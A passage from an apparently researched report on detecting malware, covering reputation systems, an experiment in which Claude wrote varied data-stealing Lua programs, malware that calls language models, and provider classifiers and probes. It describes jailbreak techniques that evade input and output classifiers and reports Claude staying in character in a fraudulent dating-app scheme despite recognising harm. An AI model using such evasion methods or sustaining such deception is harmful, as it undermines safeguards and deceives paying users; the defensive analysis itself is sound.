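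CAMP still caught much that other defences missed. It identified about five million malware downloads a month that Google's existing list of dangerous sites had not. Abu Rajab and colleagues also ran four antivirus scanners on about 8,400 files the same day CAMP flagged them. The best scanner flagged 25% of the files, and all four together flagged less than 40%. The scanners had fresh signatures but no network access, so they could not use online reputation data.

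One group of attackers shows why the approach worked. In February 2012 they were distributing a fake antivirus program that locked the victim's computer until the victim paid. The file changed about every ten minutes, and Google counted more than 41,000 versions. The attackers also used over 13,000 web addresses, half of which lasted less than seven minutes. When Google submitted one version to VirusTotal, only one of 40 antivirus products recognised it. Yet over two weeks, all the versions and web addresses came from five IP addresses. Abu Rajab and colleagues suspect that the attackers changed what common defences checked and left the rest alone. If so, the IP addresses stayed the same only because few defenders were using them.

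CAMP still relied on examining files. Its counts came partly from a separate system that ran downloads in virtual machines and labelled them, so that system's mistakes could carry over into the reputations. Reputation added a way to apply a verdict on one file to thousands of others from the same source.

It also required Google to collect information about what people download. Google deleted the addresses of files and users after two weeks and kept only the counts, for up to about three months.

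### Polonium and files that only one machine has

Symantec's reputation system, Polonium, rated files by which computers had them rather than by where they came from. *Polonium* (Chau, Nachenberg and colleagues, 2011) used reports that customers volunteered over about three years. The reports covered 48 million machines and 903 million files, with 37 billion links between a machine and a file on it.

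Polonium assumes that good files tend to be on well-kept machines and bad files on badly kept ones. It starts with three things:

- Each machine has a reputation score, which Symantec calculated from how people used the machine.
- Files that experts have already judged start with a 99% probability of being good if they are known to be good, and 1% if they are known to be bad.
- Other files start with a higher probability if many machines have them, because popular files are usually legitimate.

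The system then repeatedly updates each file's probability based on the machines that have it, and each machine's reputation based on its files. The underlying method is belief propagation.

In Polonium, each machine a file appears on is only weak evidence about the file. Polonium assumes that a good file has a probability of 0.501 of being on a good machine and 0.499 of being on a bad one. Even a perfectly reputable machine therefore multiplies the odds that a file is good by only 0.501/0.499, or about 1.004. A thousand such machines multiply the odds by about 55, but two or three hardly change them. A slight error about one machine therefore matters much more for a rare file than for a common one.

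At a false positive rate of 1%, Polonium detected 87% of malicious files that were on at least four machines. For malicious files on two or three machines, it detected only 48% after its first round of calculation, which Chau and colleagues consider too low to be useful. They report no detection rate for files on a single machine, which made up about 850 million of the 903 million files.

Polonium still raised the detection rate of Symantec's existing methods by ten percentage points when the company's experts tested it on files that customers were encountering. Its successor, Aesop, also used the tendency of some files to appear together on the same machines. *Guilt by Association* reports that Aesop detected 99.6% of malware with a false positive rate of 0.01%, and labelled 79% of malicious files more than a week before the best existing techniques did. But both systems learn from files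 that several machines share, so they have little to learn from when an attacker makes a new file for every victim.

### When being new counts against a file

Reputation systems can treat a file's lack of history as evidence that it is malicious. Popular software is usually identical on thousands of computers, while malware that changes for every victim is always new. The more attackers vary their malware, the more it stands out from ordinary software.

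CAMP used this idea by adding a third verdict, "unknown", to "benign" and "malicious". A download was "unknown" when Google had never analysed the file, no trusted publisher had signed it, and neither the file nor the website was popular. The browser then warned that people did not commonly download the file and offered to delete it. When the fake antivirus campaign began, Chrome users received this warning even though Google had no sample of the program.

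To check how reliable the verdict was, Abu Rajab and colleagues followed the websites behind unknown files for ten days. By the next day, 74% of the sites had disappeared from users' download requests, and the researchers suspect these belonged to attackers who kept moving. Another 8% later received a clean verdict, but when the researchers examined the most popular of these by hand, almost all were distributing something dangerous. This is good evidence about the busiest sites, but much weaker evidence about small ones, such as the site of an honest developer with a handful of users.

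Rarity alone is much weaker evidence. Chau and colleagues believe that the files they saw on only one machine include both mutated malware and legitimate software. Some legitimate programs change during installation or when they first run, which can leave each computer with a slightly different file. These single-machine files made up 94% of all files, so a scanner that flagged all of them as malicious would be useless. CAMP could use rarity because it checked only downloads, where unique legitimate files are less common, and combined rarity with the missing digital signature and the unfamiliar website.

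How well newness signals malice depends on how many legitimate files are also new. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 of 10,000 downloads are malicious and that all 100 are new. If 5% of the legitimate downloads are also new, that adds 495 new files. About one in six new files is then malicious, compared with one in a hundred downloads overall. Newness is therefore a useful warning sign, though most people who see the warning have downloaded something harmless.

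These mistakes harm new developers rather than established companies. A small company's first program has no history, and a warning discourages the downloads that would give it one. A digital signature from a recognised authority moved a program out of CAMP's unknown category, but a publisher needed at least 90 days without any sign of malware to join the browser's trusted list.

Language models could weaken the signal further if many people use them to write small programs for themselves. If half of the legitimate downloads in the example were new, instead of 5%, only about one in 50 new files would be malicious.

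Unfamiliar output gives a language model provider no reason for suspicion, because nearly every answer is new, whether it contains malware or a harmless script for renaming photographs. Reputation can still attach to whatever stays the same between requests, as it did with the five IP addresses. For a provider, this is mostly the account.

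## How much does malicious code written by language models vary?

Two answers to the same request are almost always different files, but that alone is weak evidence of how hard they are to detect. Hortea and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial model from Anthropic, write one data-stealing program 200 times and compared the results. The programs varied widely in structure, yet a handful of short signatures covered all of them. Both findings depend heavily on the design of the experiment.

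### Two hundred versions of one program

The program had four parts. One searched folders for certain types of file, one encrypted the files, one sent them to a server, and a control script ran the other three in order. Claude wrote all four in Lua, a small programming language whose programs can run as plain text. A scanner on the victim's computer would therefore examine the code just as the model wrote it.

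Lua also has few built-in functions, so the model has to write more of the code itself. Hortea and colleagues chose it partly because this leaves the most room for variation. In a language with a ready-made encryption library, many of the programs would probably have called the same function and looked more alike.

The comparison included only working programs, because broken code can differ from other code in many ways that are no use to an attacker. A second instance of Claude wrote tests for the first three parts. A conventional script then ran the complete program against a mock server on the same machine and checked that the files arrived intact. Code that failed went back to the model with the error message.

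For 100 of the programs, the request described only what the code should do. For the other 100, the request also included a list of earlier programs' designs and an instruction to use a new one.

### Different structure, similar meaning

Within each half, Hortea and colleagues compared every program with every other, which gives 4,950 pairs for each part. They removed comments first and then used two measures:

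- Structural distance treats a program as a tree, in which a loop, for example, branches into the instructions inside it. It counts the fewest nodes that someone would have to add, delete or change to turn one tree into the other, and divides by the number of nodes in the larger tree. If 60 changes turn a tree of 160 nodes into one of 200, the distance is 60/200, or 0.3.
- Semantic distance relies on UniXcoder, a model trained on code, which turns each program into a list of numbers called an embedding. Programs with a similar purpose should get embeddings that point in similar directions. The distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 when the directions are the same.

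The averages were as follows.

| Part of the program | Structural, variety not requested | Structural, variety requested | Semantic, variety not requested | Semantic, variety requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File search | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.065 | 0.076 |
| Encryption | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Sending | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Control script | 0.085 | 0.38 | 0.025 | 0.14 |

Three of the four parts varied a good deal even when the request didn't mention variety. In the file search, 60 programs used a function that calls itself for each subfolder, and 40 kept a list of folders still to visit. Of the encryption parts, 89 shared one general design but differed in detail, and their length ranged from 60 to 305 lines.

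All 100 sending parts used the same network protocol, data encoding and ten-second timeout. Other protocols would have worked, since some of the later programs used them. These shared features resemble the regularities that the people who wrote 1990s mutation engines overlooked in their output, and a defender could use them in the same way.

Asking for variety affected some parts of the program more than others. All 100 encryption parts now had different designs, with a structural distance of at least 0.26 between any two. The control script changed most. The sending part barely changed on average, because the model mostly replaced its old usual choices with new ones. It used one encoding in 92% of the programs and sent the data in pieces in 99%. Two combinations of choices accounted for 86% of the programs.

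Claude did not run out of designs over 100 programs. When the request didn't mention variety, a new encryption part differed from the earlier ones by 0.43 on average near the start of the run and by 0.36 at the end. But the Storm worm had more than 40,000 variants, and the experiment can't show whether the variety would last over that many programs.

### Do the variants still form a family?

Antivirus makers often sort new files into families by similarity, so that an analyst's work on one file can cover many others. Hortea and colleagues tested this approach with DBSCAN, a clustering method that builds groups around programs with enough close neighbours and labels the rest as noise. When the request asked for variety and the programs were compared by structure, DBSCAN labelled 88% to 93% of them as noise in three of the four parts.

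The paper attributes this fragmentation to the request for variety, but its numbers are more mixed. The file search was already 91% noise without that request. For the sending part, noise fell from 81% to 2% when the prompt asked for variety.

These percentages also depend on the radius within which two programs count as neighbours, since a larger radius never leaves more noise. The researchers set the radius separately for each case, usually choosing the value that gave the most clearly separated groups. For the sending part it was 0.05 in one half and 0.35 in the other, and that difference alone could explain much of the fall. The test is decent evidence that sorting by structure can fail, but it gives a poor estimate of how often it would fail for an antivirus maker that had tuned its own method.

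The embeddings gave nearly the opposite result. When variety was requested, the programs formed a single cluster in three of the four parts. If every new version lands close to the known ones, a few samples might be enough to flag the rest. Hortea and colleagues treat the result as bad news for defenders because the embedding model can't tell the variants apart, but a defender doesn't need to tell them apart to recognise the family.

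Whether that would work depends on how similar the embeddings of legitimate programs are to those of malware, and the study included no legitimate programs. If UniXcoder gives backup tools embeddings close to the malware's, a detector built this way would flag them too. Without that comparison, an average distance of 0.1 is hard to interpret, since two unrelated Lua programs might not be much further apart. The researchers also split long programs into pieces and averaged the embeddings, which may have obscured real differences.

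### What a single signature could catch

In the last test, Hortea and colleagues looked for fixed sequences of one to ten tokens (the names, numbers and symbols that make up code). They ignored sequences that contained only Lua's keywords, operators and standard function names, since those also appear in ordinary programs. They then counted how many of the remaining sequences a scanner would need to cover all 100 versions of each part.

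One signature was enough for the sending part and the control script at every sequence length, whether or not the request mentioned variety. With sequences of ten tokens, the encryption part needed three signatures when the request didn't mention variety. When it did, the encryption part and the file search needed two each.

According to the paper's abstract, a single signature detects every program. That claim is fair for a scanner that sees the complete program, because every program includes a control script. A scanner that sees only the encryption part would need up to three signatures.

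A bigger qualification is that some of the shared sequences came from the researchers' instructions. The researchers built the program from separate parts that had to fit together, so they specified the file names and how the parts connected. They also specified the messages that the control script prints and a pause of 0.2 seconds between files. Hortea and colleagues mention the identical pause as a sign of how little the control scripts varied, but the instructions required it. The signature test therefore partly measured how faithfully Claude followed instructions.

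This makes the result narrower, though still useful. A model tends to preserve whatever its instructions specify, and an attacker whose tool has several parts needs them to keep working together. The connections between the parts suit the kind of signature that Mathur and Kapoor wanted against Storm, because a person would have to change the instructions to defeat it. The paper calls the variety "wide but shallow", which fairly describes these 200 programs but has not yet been shown to hold for model-written malware in general.

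The test also favored the scanner. The researchers chose the best signatures after looking at all 100 versions, whereas an analyst usually starts with a few. Any sequence common to all 100 is in the first sample, but the analyst has to guess which of that sample's sequences will recur. The study also didn't scan any legitimate programs, so it gives no false positive rate for these signatures. Nobody has shown that they match legitimate code as rarely as the old DOS signatures did.

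The experiment did not test behavioural detection. All 200 programs opened many files, encrypted the contents and sent them away, which is what a behavioural detector would look for.

### A dollar or two per program

The paper puts the cost of a working program at $0.41 when the request doesn't mention variety and $0.73 when it does. These figures assume a discount for text that the model has already processed, and without it they are $0.44 and $1.16. All four figures leave out the calls that wrote tests, which were nearly 80% as numerous as the calls that wrote code. If each test call cost as much as each code call, the undiscounted figures would rise to about $0.79 and $2.06.

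Any of these prices is trivial compared with the weeks or months of work that a skilled virus writer once put into a mutation engine. Once an engine such as Storm's exists, however, each further copy costs almost nothing. An attacker who pays more to use a language model gets code with a new structure, but one who only needs new hashes has no reason to pay for it.

Generating varied programs could also draw the provider's attention. Each program took at least seven calls to the model, and all 200 took 1,536. Requests for a new encryption design were about 16 times as long as plain ones because they included the record of earlier designs. The provider would see roughly 1,500 requests about parts of the same program, even though the 200 results would look unfamiliar to an antivirus maker.

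Hortea and colleagues also tried seven small models that run on an ordinary computer, where no provider could monitor them. The models had between 20 million and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that roughly determine a model's size. In 19,771 attempts at the file search alone, the five smallest never produced a working program. The second largest succeeded 0.5% of the time, and the largest 5.1% (126 of 2,480 attempts).

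Those 126 programs varied more than Claude's by both measures, with an average structural distance of 0.452 and semantic distance of 0.416. The paper attributes this to errors such as stray text and unfinished blocks of code. That explanation is a little odd, because a Lua file with an unfinished block doesn't run, and these programs had supposedly passed their tests. But if it is even partly right, a high distance can indicate bad code, and studies that measure variety without checking that the programs work will overstate it.

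The abstract concludes that current open-weights models, which anyone can download, are too unreliable for this task. The experiment supports this conclusion only for very small models. The largest model tested belonged to the Qwen2.5-Coder family. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in 2025 that the malware LameHug already uses a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family to write its commands.

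### Malware that calls a model while it runs

In this experiment, the model finished its work before any program could reach a victim. Some malware instead contacts a model from the victim's computer and only then gets part of its code. PROMPTFLUX, which was meant to have Gemini rewrite it, is the best-known attempt to make malware change constantly this way.

Google Threat Intelligence Group identified the PROMPTFLUX malware in early June 2025. In the samples that Google describes, the program could ask Gemini for new code and record the answers in a log file, but the author had disabled the function that was supposed to update the program. The program also limited its calls to Gemini. It looks like a test, and we don't know whether the rewrites would have worked or evaded a scanner.

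HONESTCUE, which fetches part of its code from Gemini, seems to be at a similar stage. A single user submitted many samples to VirusTotal, each only slightly different from the last. Google Threat Intelligence Group takes this as a sign of one person or a small group, perhaps checking which antivirus products would detect the samples.

By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group had listed four malware families whose developers used models to disguise code, and it described such uses as often experimental. Besides PROMPTFLUX and HONESTCUE, the list includes CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, which attackers linked to Russia have used against Ukrainian organisations. These two are disguised with harmless filler code written by a model. The filler is rather conspicuous, since comments in CANFAIL label unused blocks of code and LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight saving setting in 32 places.

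### Keys and prompts as new invariants

A program that calls a hosted model must identify itself to the provider and send a prompt. In most cases so far, the author has written an API key and the prompt into the program. The key and prompt stay the same in every copy, even if the model's answers differ every time, so either can serve as a signature.

Researchers at SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, used this to search for such malware. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro describe two methods in *LABScon25 Replay*. One is to search for API keys. Each provider's keys have a recognisable format, and OpenAI's contain a fixed identifier, so one signature can match any OpenAI key. The researchers searched a year of files on VirusTotal and found more than 7,000 files containing a total of more than 6,000 different keys.

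Most of those files were harmless. Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* describes them mainly as leaks, with keys left in programs that were not malicious. A key is a sign that a program calls a model, but a lot of ordinary software does that too. As a general warning sign, it therefore has the same weakness as newness in a reputation system. A specific key that an analyst has already found in malware is much stronger evidence.

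The other method is to search for prompts, which can also reveal what the program uses the model for. The researchers searched files for text structured like instructions to a model and had a small language model judge whether the intent was malicious. They found several previously unreported offensive tools this way.

The most notable example was MalTerminal, a Windows program that has its operator choose between ransomware and a reverse shell, which gives an attacker remote control of a computer. It then uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to write the code. A scanner would find no ransomware code in the file because GPT-4 has not written it yet, but the file does contain the API key and the prompts.

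MalTerminal connects to a since-retired part of OpenAI's API, so eSecurity Planet's *MalTerminal Malware Turns GPT-4 Into a Ransomware Factory* infers that it dates from before November 2023, which would make it the earliest known malware of this kind. The Hacker News (2025) reports no evidence that anybody deployed it, and Recorded Future's *AI Malware* considers it almost certainly a harmless experiment. MalTerminal also has a feature that writes a malware analysis report on the code it has just generated.

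Both invariants have limits. A prompt can look innocent, as HONESTCUE's does, so a search for malicious intent would probably miss it until an analyst has a sample that shows the exact wording.

API keys matter most to the provider, which can revoke a key and cut off every copy of the program that depends on it. But according to Google Threat Intelligence Group, the operators of the Android malware PROMPTSPY could send it new Gemini keys from their control server, so revoking the original key would not necessarily stop the program. A scanner could still find the original key in the file.

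The malware CLOSEDQUORUM relies on models from several companies. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) describes how it consults DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini before choosing its next action, and can continue without one of them. No single provider can shut it down by cutting off access. However, antivirus makers may find it easier to detect, since it is unusual for a program to contact four AI services in a row.

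### How common is it?

Field reports from 2026 give very different impressions, mainly because they count different things. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported few cases in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026). It collected 405 malicious or suspicious files with some connection to AI, searched for them on its customers' computers, and found 12 (3%). The rest were mostly demonstrations, security tests and ordinary malware that used the name of an AI product as bait.

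None of the 12 malware files seems to have called a model while running. Seven were versions of FunkSec, ransomware that its developers probably wrote with a model's help. They built all seven within six days in January 2025. The company's products raised alerts for all 12 files, and Unit 42 concludes that existing defences catch this malware as well as any other.

The data don't fully support that conclusion. The records from customers' computers end in June 2025, the month Google identified PROMPTFLUX and three months before it first saw HONESTCUE. Unit 42 also searched by hash, which would undercount programs that change with every copy. Since the files came from collections of known samples, the perfect detection rate is weak evidence about malware that nobody has recognised yet.

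Arctic Wolf, another security company, reports far larger numbers. Between February 2025 and February 2026, 22,331 files in several malware collections matched its signatures for AI involvement. About 8% of them, or roughly 1,800, contained code for calling a model while running, and about 7% contained a key. Much of this use was still primitive, such as asking a model to choose names or write messages.

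The signatures rely on the model's habits. They match tutorial-style comments, numbered steps, emoji and, in code from the Chinese model DeepSeek, leftover citation markers from web searches. These traces can appear even when the code is new each time. But they come from malware writers who paste in a model's answer without tidying it, so the count probably leaves out the more careful ones. Arctic Wolf could link only 1.4% of the files to known attack groups.

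Signature-based antivirus products had detected nothing in 39% of the files when Arctic Wolf collected them. The company interprets this as a sign of evasion or new code, which surely explains some of the cases, but other files may have been harmless or broken. Arctic Wolf found programs that failed immediately because they tried to load a software library that doesn't exist, and there is little reason for a scanner to flag a program that can't do anything.

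The two reports are compatible if thousands of people are experimenting but few of the results reach a victim. By late 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group had seen only two malware families, LameHug and QUIETVAULT, query a language model during real operations. QUIETVAULT stole passwords and similar secrets from software developers, and used AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to look for more.

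Counting malware that contains a key or a prompt also misses attackers who use a model only before they deploy the malware. The Russian operators had agents rebuild their malware whenever a security product caught it, and the finished program did not need to contact a model. A file made that way may contain neither a key nor a prompt, and the best record of how it was made is the requests the provider received.

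## What can classifiers of prompts and outputs catch?

A large provider receives far more requests than its staff could read, so software has to sort them first. That software is usually a classifier, which scores how likely a text is to break the provider's rules. The provider sets a threshold and either blocks texts that score above it or passes them on for a closer look.

### Learning from examples

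To build a learned classifier, developers collect many examples, label each one as prohibited or allowed, and train the classifier until its scores match the labels. They don't write the pattern by hand, which an analyst has to do for a signature.

Most of these classifiers start out as ordinary language models, which represent texts with similar meanings in similar ways. A classifier that has learned to give a high score to a request for ransomware in English will probably do the same for that request in French, or in words that no training example contained. Code works similarly, and the embeddings that Hortea and colleagues tested put most versions of their program close together even though the versions differed in structure.

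A classifier can catch malicious output that nobody has seen before, which a signature usually can't, but the next variant may still score below the threshold. A classifier can also generalise too far and flag a lecture about ransomware because it resembles a request for ransomware. Lowering the threshold catches more misuse but also produces more of these false positives.

### Before, during and after the answer

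An input classifier checks the request before the model starts to answer. Blocking a request at this stage saves the compute needed to generate an answer, but the classifier has to assess the likely answer from the request alone.

An output classifier reads what the model wrote. Chat apps usually show an answer while the model is still writing it, so the classifier has to score unfinished text and stop the answer when the score gets too high, by which point the user has already seen the beginning.

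A probe doesn't read text at all. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and for each token it computes long lists of numbers called activations. These encode what the model has worked out about the text so far. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

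Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Probes take little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. A probe requires access to the model's internals, which the provider has but an antivirus maker doesn't.

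Providers can also classify conversations after they have ended. This is too late to block an answer, but nobody is waiting for the result, so the provider can use a larger and slower model. If that model flags misuse, the provider can ban the account. This only works if the provider has kept the conversation.

### Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented system of this type comes from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built it from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. In one example, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry and prohibit help with acquiring restricted chemicals.

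1. A model without safety training writes requests for every category in the constitution, then harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Language models paraphrase these examples, translate them and combine them with known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards.
3. The researchers add harmless requests and answers from contractors, to keep false alarms down.
4. They train an input classifier and an output classifier on the whole collection.

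The second step deals with variation, because a hundred paraphrases with the same label teach the classifier to ignore differences in wording. Someone writing signatures would need a new pattern for each paraphrase.

The output classifier predicts at every token whether the complete answer will be harmful. Training penalises wrong predictions at every position, so the classifier learns to recognise a harmful answer early.

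Sharma and colleagues tested two versions. They invited 405 people to attack the first, a prototype, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every question in a subject. Participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype refused substantially more legitimate requests than later versions.

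The other version used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. In an automated test, the model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers, compared with 14% without them. Refusals on Anthropic's chat app rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about one request in 260, and the cost of running the model rose by 23.7%. These modest increases were measured on this version, while the thousands of hours of human attacks were on the first, so Sharma and colleagues did not show that one system could both withstand such attacks and keep refusals and running costs low.

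The human test also exposed a programming error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. One participant briefly appeared to have found a universal jailbreak this way.

### A cheaper successor

Further attacks on the 2025 design exploited its use of separate classifiers for inputs and outputs. Some spread a prohibited request through a long harmless text, so the input classifier missed it. Others had the model answer in coded language that made little sense without the prompt, and the output classifier had no access to the prompt.

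Such disguises make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly without a disguise, but only 49% and 32.3% under two of the attacks. The gap between the latter two scores worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

Their remedy is an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and the answer so far together. It takes more compute because a larger model has to read everything, so they also built a cascade. A classifier that needs little compute checks all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a better one. The first classifier can raise many false alarms because they lead to a second check instead of a refusal. If the first classifier uses c₁ compute per exchange, the second uses c₂, and a share q of traffic goes on to the second check, the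 average compute per exchange is c₁ + q·c₂. In the final system, a probe does the first check, so c₁ is close to zero, and q is about 5.5%.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it produced answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of eight questions about the same kinds of weapons.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk jailbreaks per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
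|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is clearly large. If the older design in this table cost about as much as the 2025 design, the final system would add less than 1% to the cost of running the model.

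The evidence that the final system is more robust is weaker. Testers found one high-risk jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts, and at the older design's rate they would have found three or four. A difference that small could be partly luck, and the prize rules and questions also changed between some of the tests. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. But the two-classifier cascade had passed the same kind of test before experts outside the prize programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

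The refusal rate fell from the 0.38% reported in 2025 to 0.05%, but most of that fall came before the researchers added the exchange classifier or the probe. The older design in the table already had a refusal rate of 0.073%. The rate also depends on where the researchers set the threshold.

Combining the probe with a classifier saved money and also improved detection. On about 7,000 recorded attempts, the pair missed fewer harmful answers than either did alone, and fewer than two ordinary classifiers together. This suggests that probes and classifiers make different mistakes. The probe by itself flagged more harmless scientific requests, which may be a drawback.

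Some evidence also comes from real use. Anthropic's 2026 misuse report describes a bird flu researcher in a country where the company offers no service. The researcher's exchanges about high-risk research all took place on two of Anthropic's weakest models, which Anthropic attributes to the biology classifiers on its stronger ones. The classifiers did not stop the researcher from using Claude, but they limited how capable the help was.

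None of these results is about malware. Few people have a legitimate need for detailed help with nerve agents, so a classifier can block most of that subject without refusing many legitimate requests. But malware consists of ordinary programming, which is one of the main things customers pay for.

### Classifiers for cyber misuse

Classifiers have a lot of malware development to find. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 (67%) had used Claude to develop malware, and nearly 65% had used it to disguise files or information. The sample includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, so we can't use it to estimate what share of misuse the company finds.

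According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic now blocks some activities, such as ransomware development and mass data theft, as soon as someone requests them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model it released in September, describes how this works. A probe checks all traffic and escalates anything that seems related to cybersecurity. The probe's score and the verdict of a second classifier, a trained language model, then determine whether Anthropic blocks the conversation. Anthropic trained this second classifier on prohibited exchanges and on attacks written by other models. It gave extra weight to long tasks by coding agents because it considers these the main route to widespread abuse.

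On most of Anthropic's services, a blocked request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The safeguard is therefore meant to keep attackers from using the new model's considerable extra ability, though they may still get some help from the older one. With the safeguards off, the new model wrote working exploits in 245 of 250 trials that started from known Firefox crashes, although the test left out some of the browser's defences.

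The classifiers "fully saturate" Anthropic's test of harmful cyber requests, meaning the test can no longer measure any improvement in them. This is a good result, but Anthropic chose the examples. The classifiers also fired consistently on every test of offensive ability the company ran, which is more telling. With them switched on, Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks.

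Classifiers that catch misuse also raise false alarms. Fable 5.1 blocks significantly less defensive programming than its predecessor, Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, two other recent Claude models. A language model decided which sessions in this comparison were purely defensive, so its mistakes also affect the figures.

Some of these false alarms are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a range of requests that the classifiers block even though they are probably harmless. An attacker who gets slightly past the threshold then reaches only these requests, not the dangerous ones. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and acknowledges that many users complained.

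That June, researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks this technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic said several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so the new classifier probably did little to hinder attackers.

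Anthropic also says it has found no "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. A jailbreak counts as critical only if it unlocks serious new abilities, works on many tasks, takes little effort to use and is easy to obtain. Anthropic expects people to find less severe ones.

### One request, two purposes

Suppose two people use the same words to ask for a program that encrypts every file in a folder with a password and deletes the originals. One wants to protect tax records before handing a laptop to a repair shop, and the other wants to lock a company's files and demand money for the password. The programs they get will do the same thing.

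An input classifier gives a malicious request and a legitimate one the same score if their text is identical. An output classifier has no better basis for telling the resulting programs apart. A probe doesn't help either, because the model's activations depend on the text and not on the user's intentions. Even with better training, the provider can only block everyone who sends this request or no one, so the detection rate for it must equal the false positive rate.

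When criminals and honest customers send the same request, a classifier can't tell them apart, so whether to block it depends on which does more harm, helping the criminals or refusing the honest customers. Suppose 1,000 people send the request and two are criminals. Blocking it stops two criminals and turns away 998 honest customers, which is worthwhile only if helping one criminal does more than 499 times as much harm as refusing one honest person. Blocking surely isn't worthwhile for a program that encrypts a folder, because free tools already do the job. It may well be worthwhile for help with a biological weapon, and Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked.

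Context can help a classifier detect misuse, for example if the person also asks for a ransom note. A coding agent may also reveal that the folder is on a hospital's server and that somebody is controlling the server from outside. But honest users often give no context, so its absence is not suspicious, and a criminal can leave it out or lie. According to the Anthropic system card, the new model is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify.

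Providers can't see the purpose of a request, so they look for something in it that tends to accompany that purpose. Fable 5.1 is allowed to search for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs, the form in which most software reaches its users. Defenders usually have the source code of the software they protect, while attackers often don't. The rule is sensible, but it can block a defender who has to check a product somebody else wrote, and it doesn't stop an attacker whose target is open-source software. Anthropic offers security workers who verify their identity a separate way to get access to such restricted features.

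Biology classifiers also struggle to separate beneficial work from harmful work. Anthropic's misuse report describes a researcher who used Claude to catalogue venom toxins and design new variants. The stated aim was to find painkillers and antidepressants, but the same methods could produce paralysing agents. The classifier let most of this through by design, because it is meant to keep novices away from known biological weapons. Anthropic concludes that in such areas "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm". It would limit its most advanced biology features to vetted users.

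### A fraud that looked like role-play

Unlike dual-use code, the text in a fraud that Anthropic uncovered in April 2026 did not itself contain the ability to do harm. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human, but Claude played the characters behind about three in four profiles. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 of these characters talked with at least 25,000 people, who had to pay for more messages after using up their allowance. The studio also hired real people for video calls to make the apps seem genuine.

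Claude wrote roughly 2.36 million messages in those two weeks. A classifier that read them all would have found flirtatious conversation and an instruction to play a character, both normal on companion apps whose users know they are talking to a machine. The fraud was in the advertising and the payments, and Anthropic reports that neither the deception nor the money was visible in any exchange.

That may be slightly too strong. The studio's instructions told the characters never to reveal that they were automated and to deflect requests for photos or video calls. An honest role-play app might give similar instructions to keep a character believable, so they are only a hint of misuse. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude also identified the conversation as harmful in its reasoning, for example when a user disclosed a serious illness, but still stayed in character.

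Each message was probably unique, but that didn't affect whether the fraud could be detected. Even a perfect classifier couldn't have identified it from any one conversation, because the facts that made it a fraud weren't there.

### Could a perfect filter exist?

Two theoretical papers argue that filters must fail for deeper reasons. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) starts from Rice's theorem, which is related to the results that Cohen used. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no method can decide correctly for every program whether it behaves that way. A filter therefore can't always tell whether generated code behaves maliciously. Like Cohen's proof, this argument assumes unlimited memory and a filter that must never be wrong, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that it does not strictly apply to real computers.

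They also offer an argument that does not depend on unlimited memory. It has three premises:

1. The model can follow instructions to put its answer into a reversible code.
2. A harmful text in code is still harmful if the reader can decode it.
3. The filter sees only the answer and doesn't know which codes the reader knows.

Any text the filter allows might then be the coded form of a text it forbids. By the second premise, the filter would have to forbid the allowed text too. The same is true of every text it allows, so a consistent filter must either allow everything or forbid everything.

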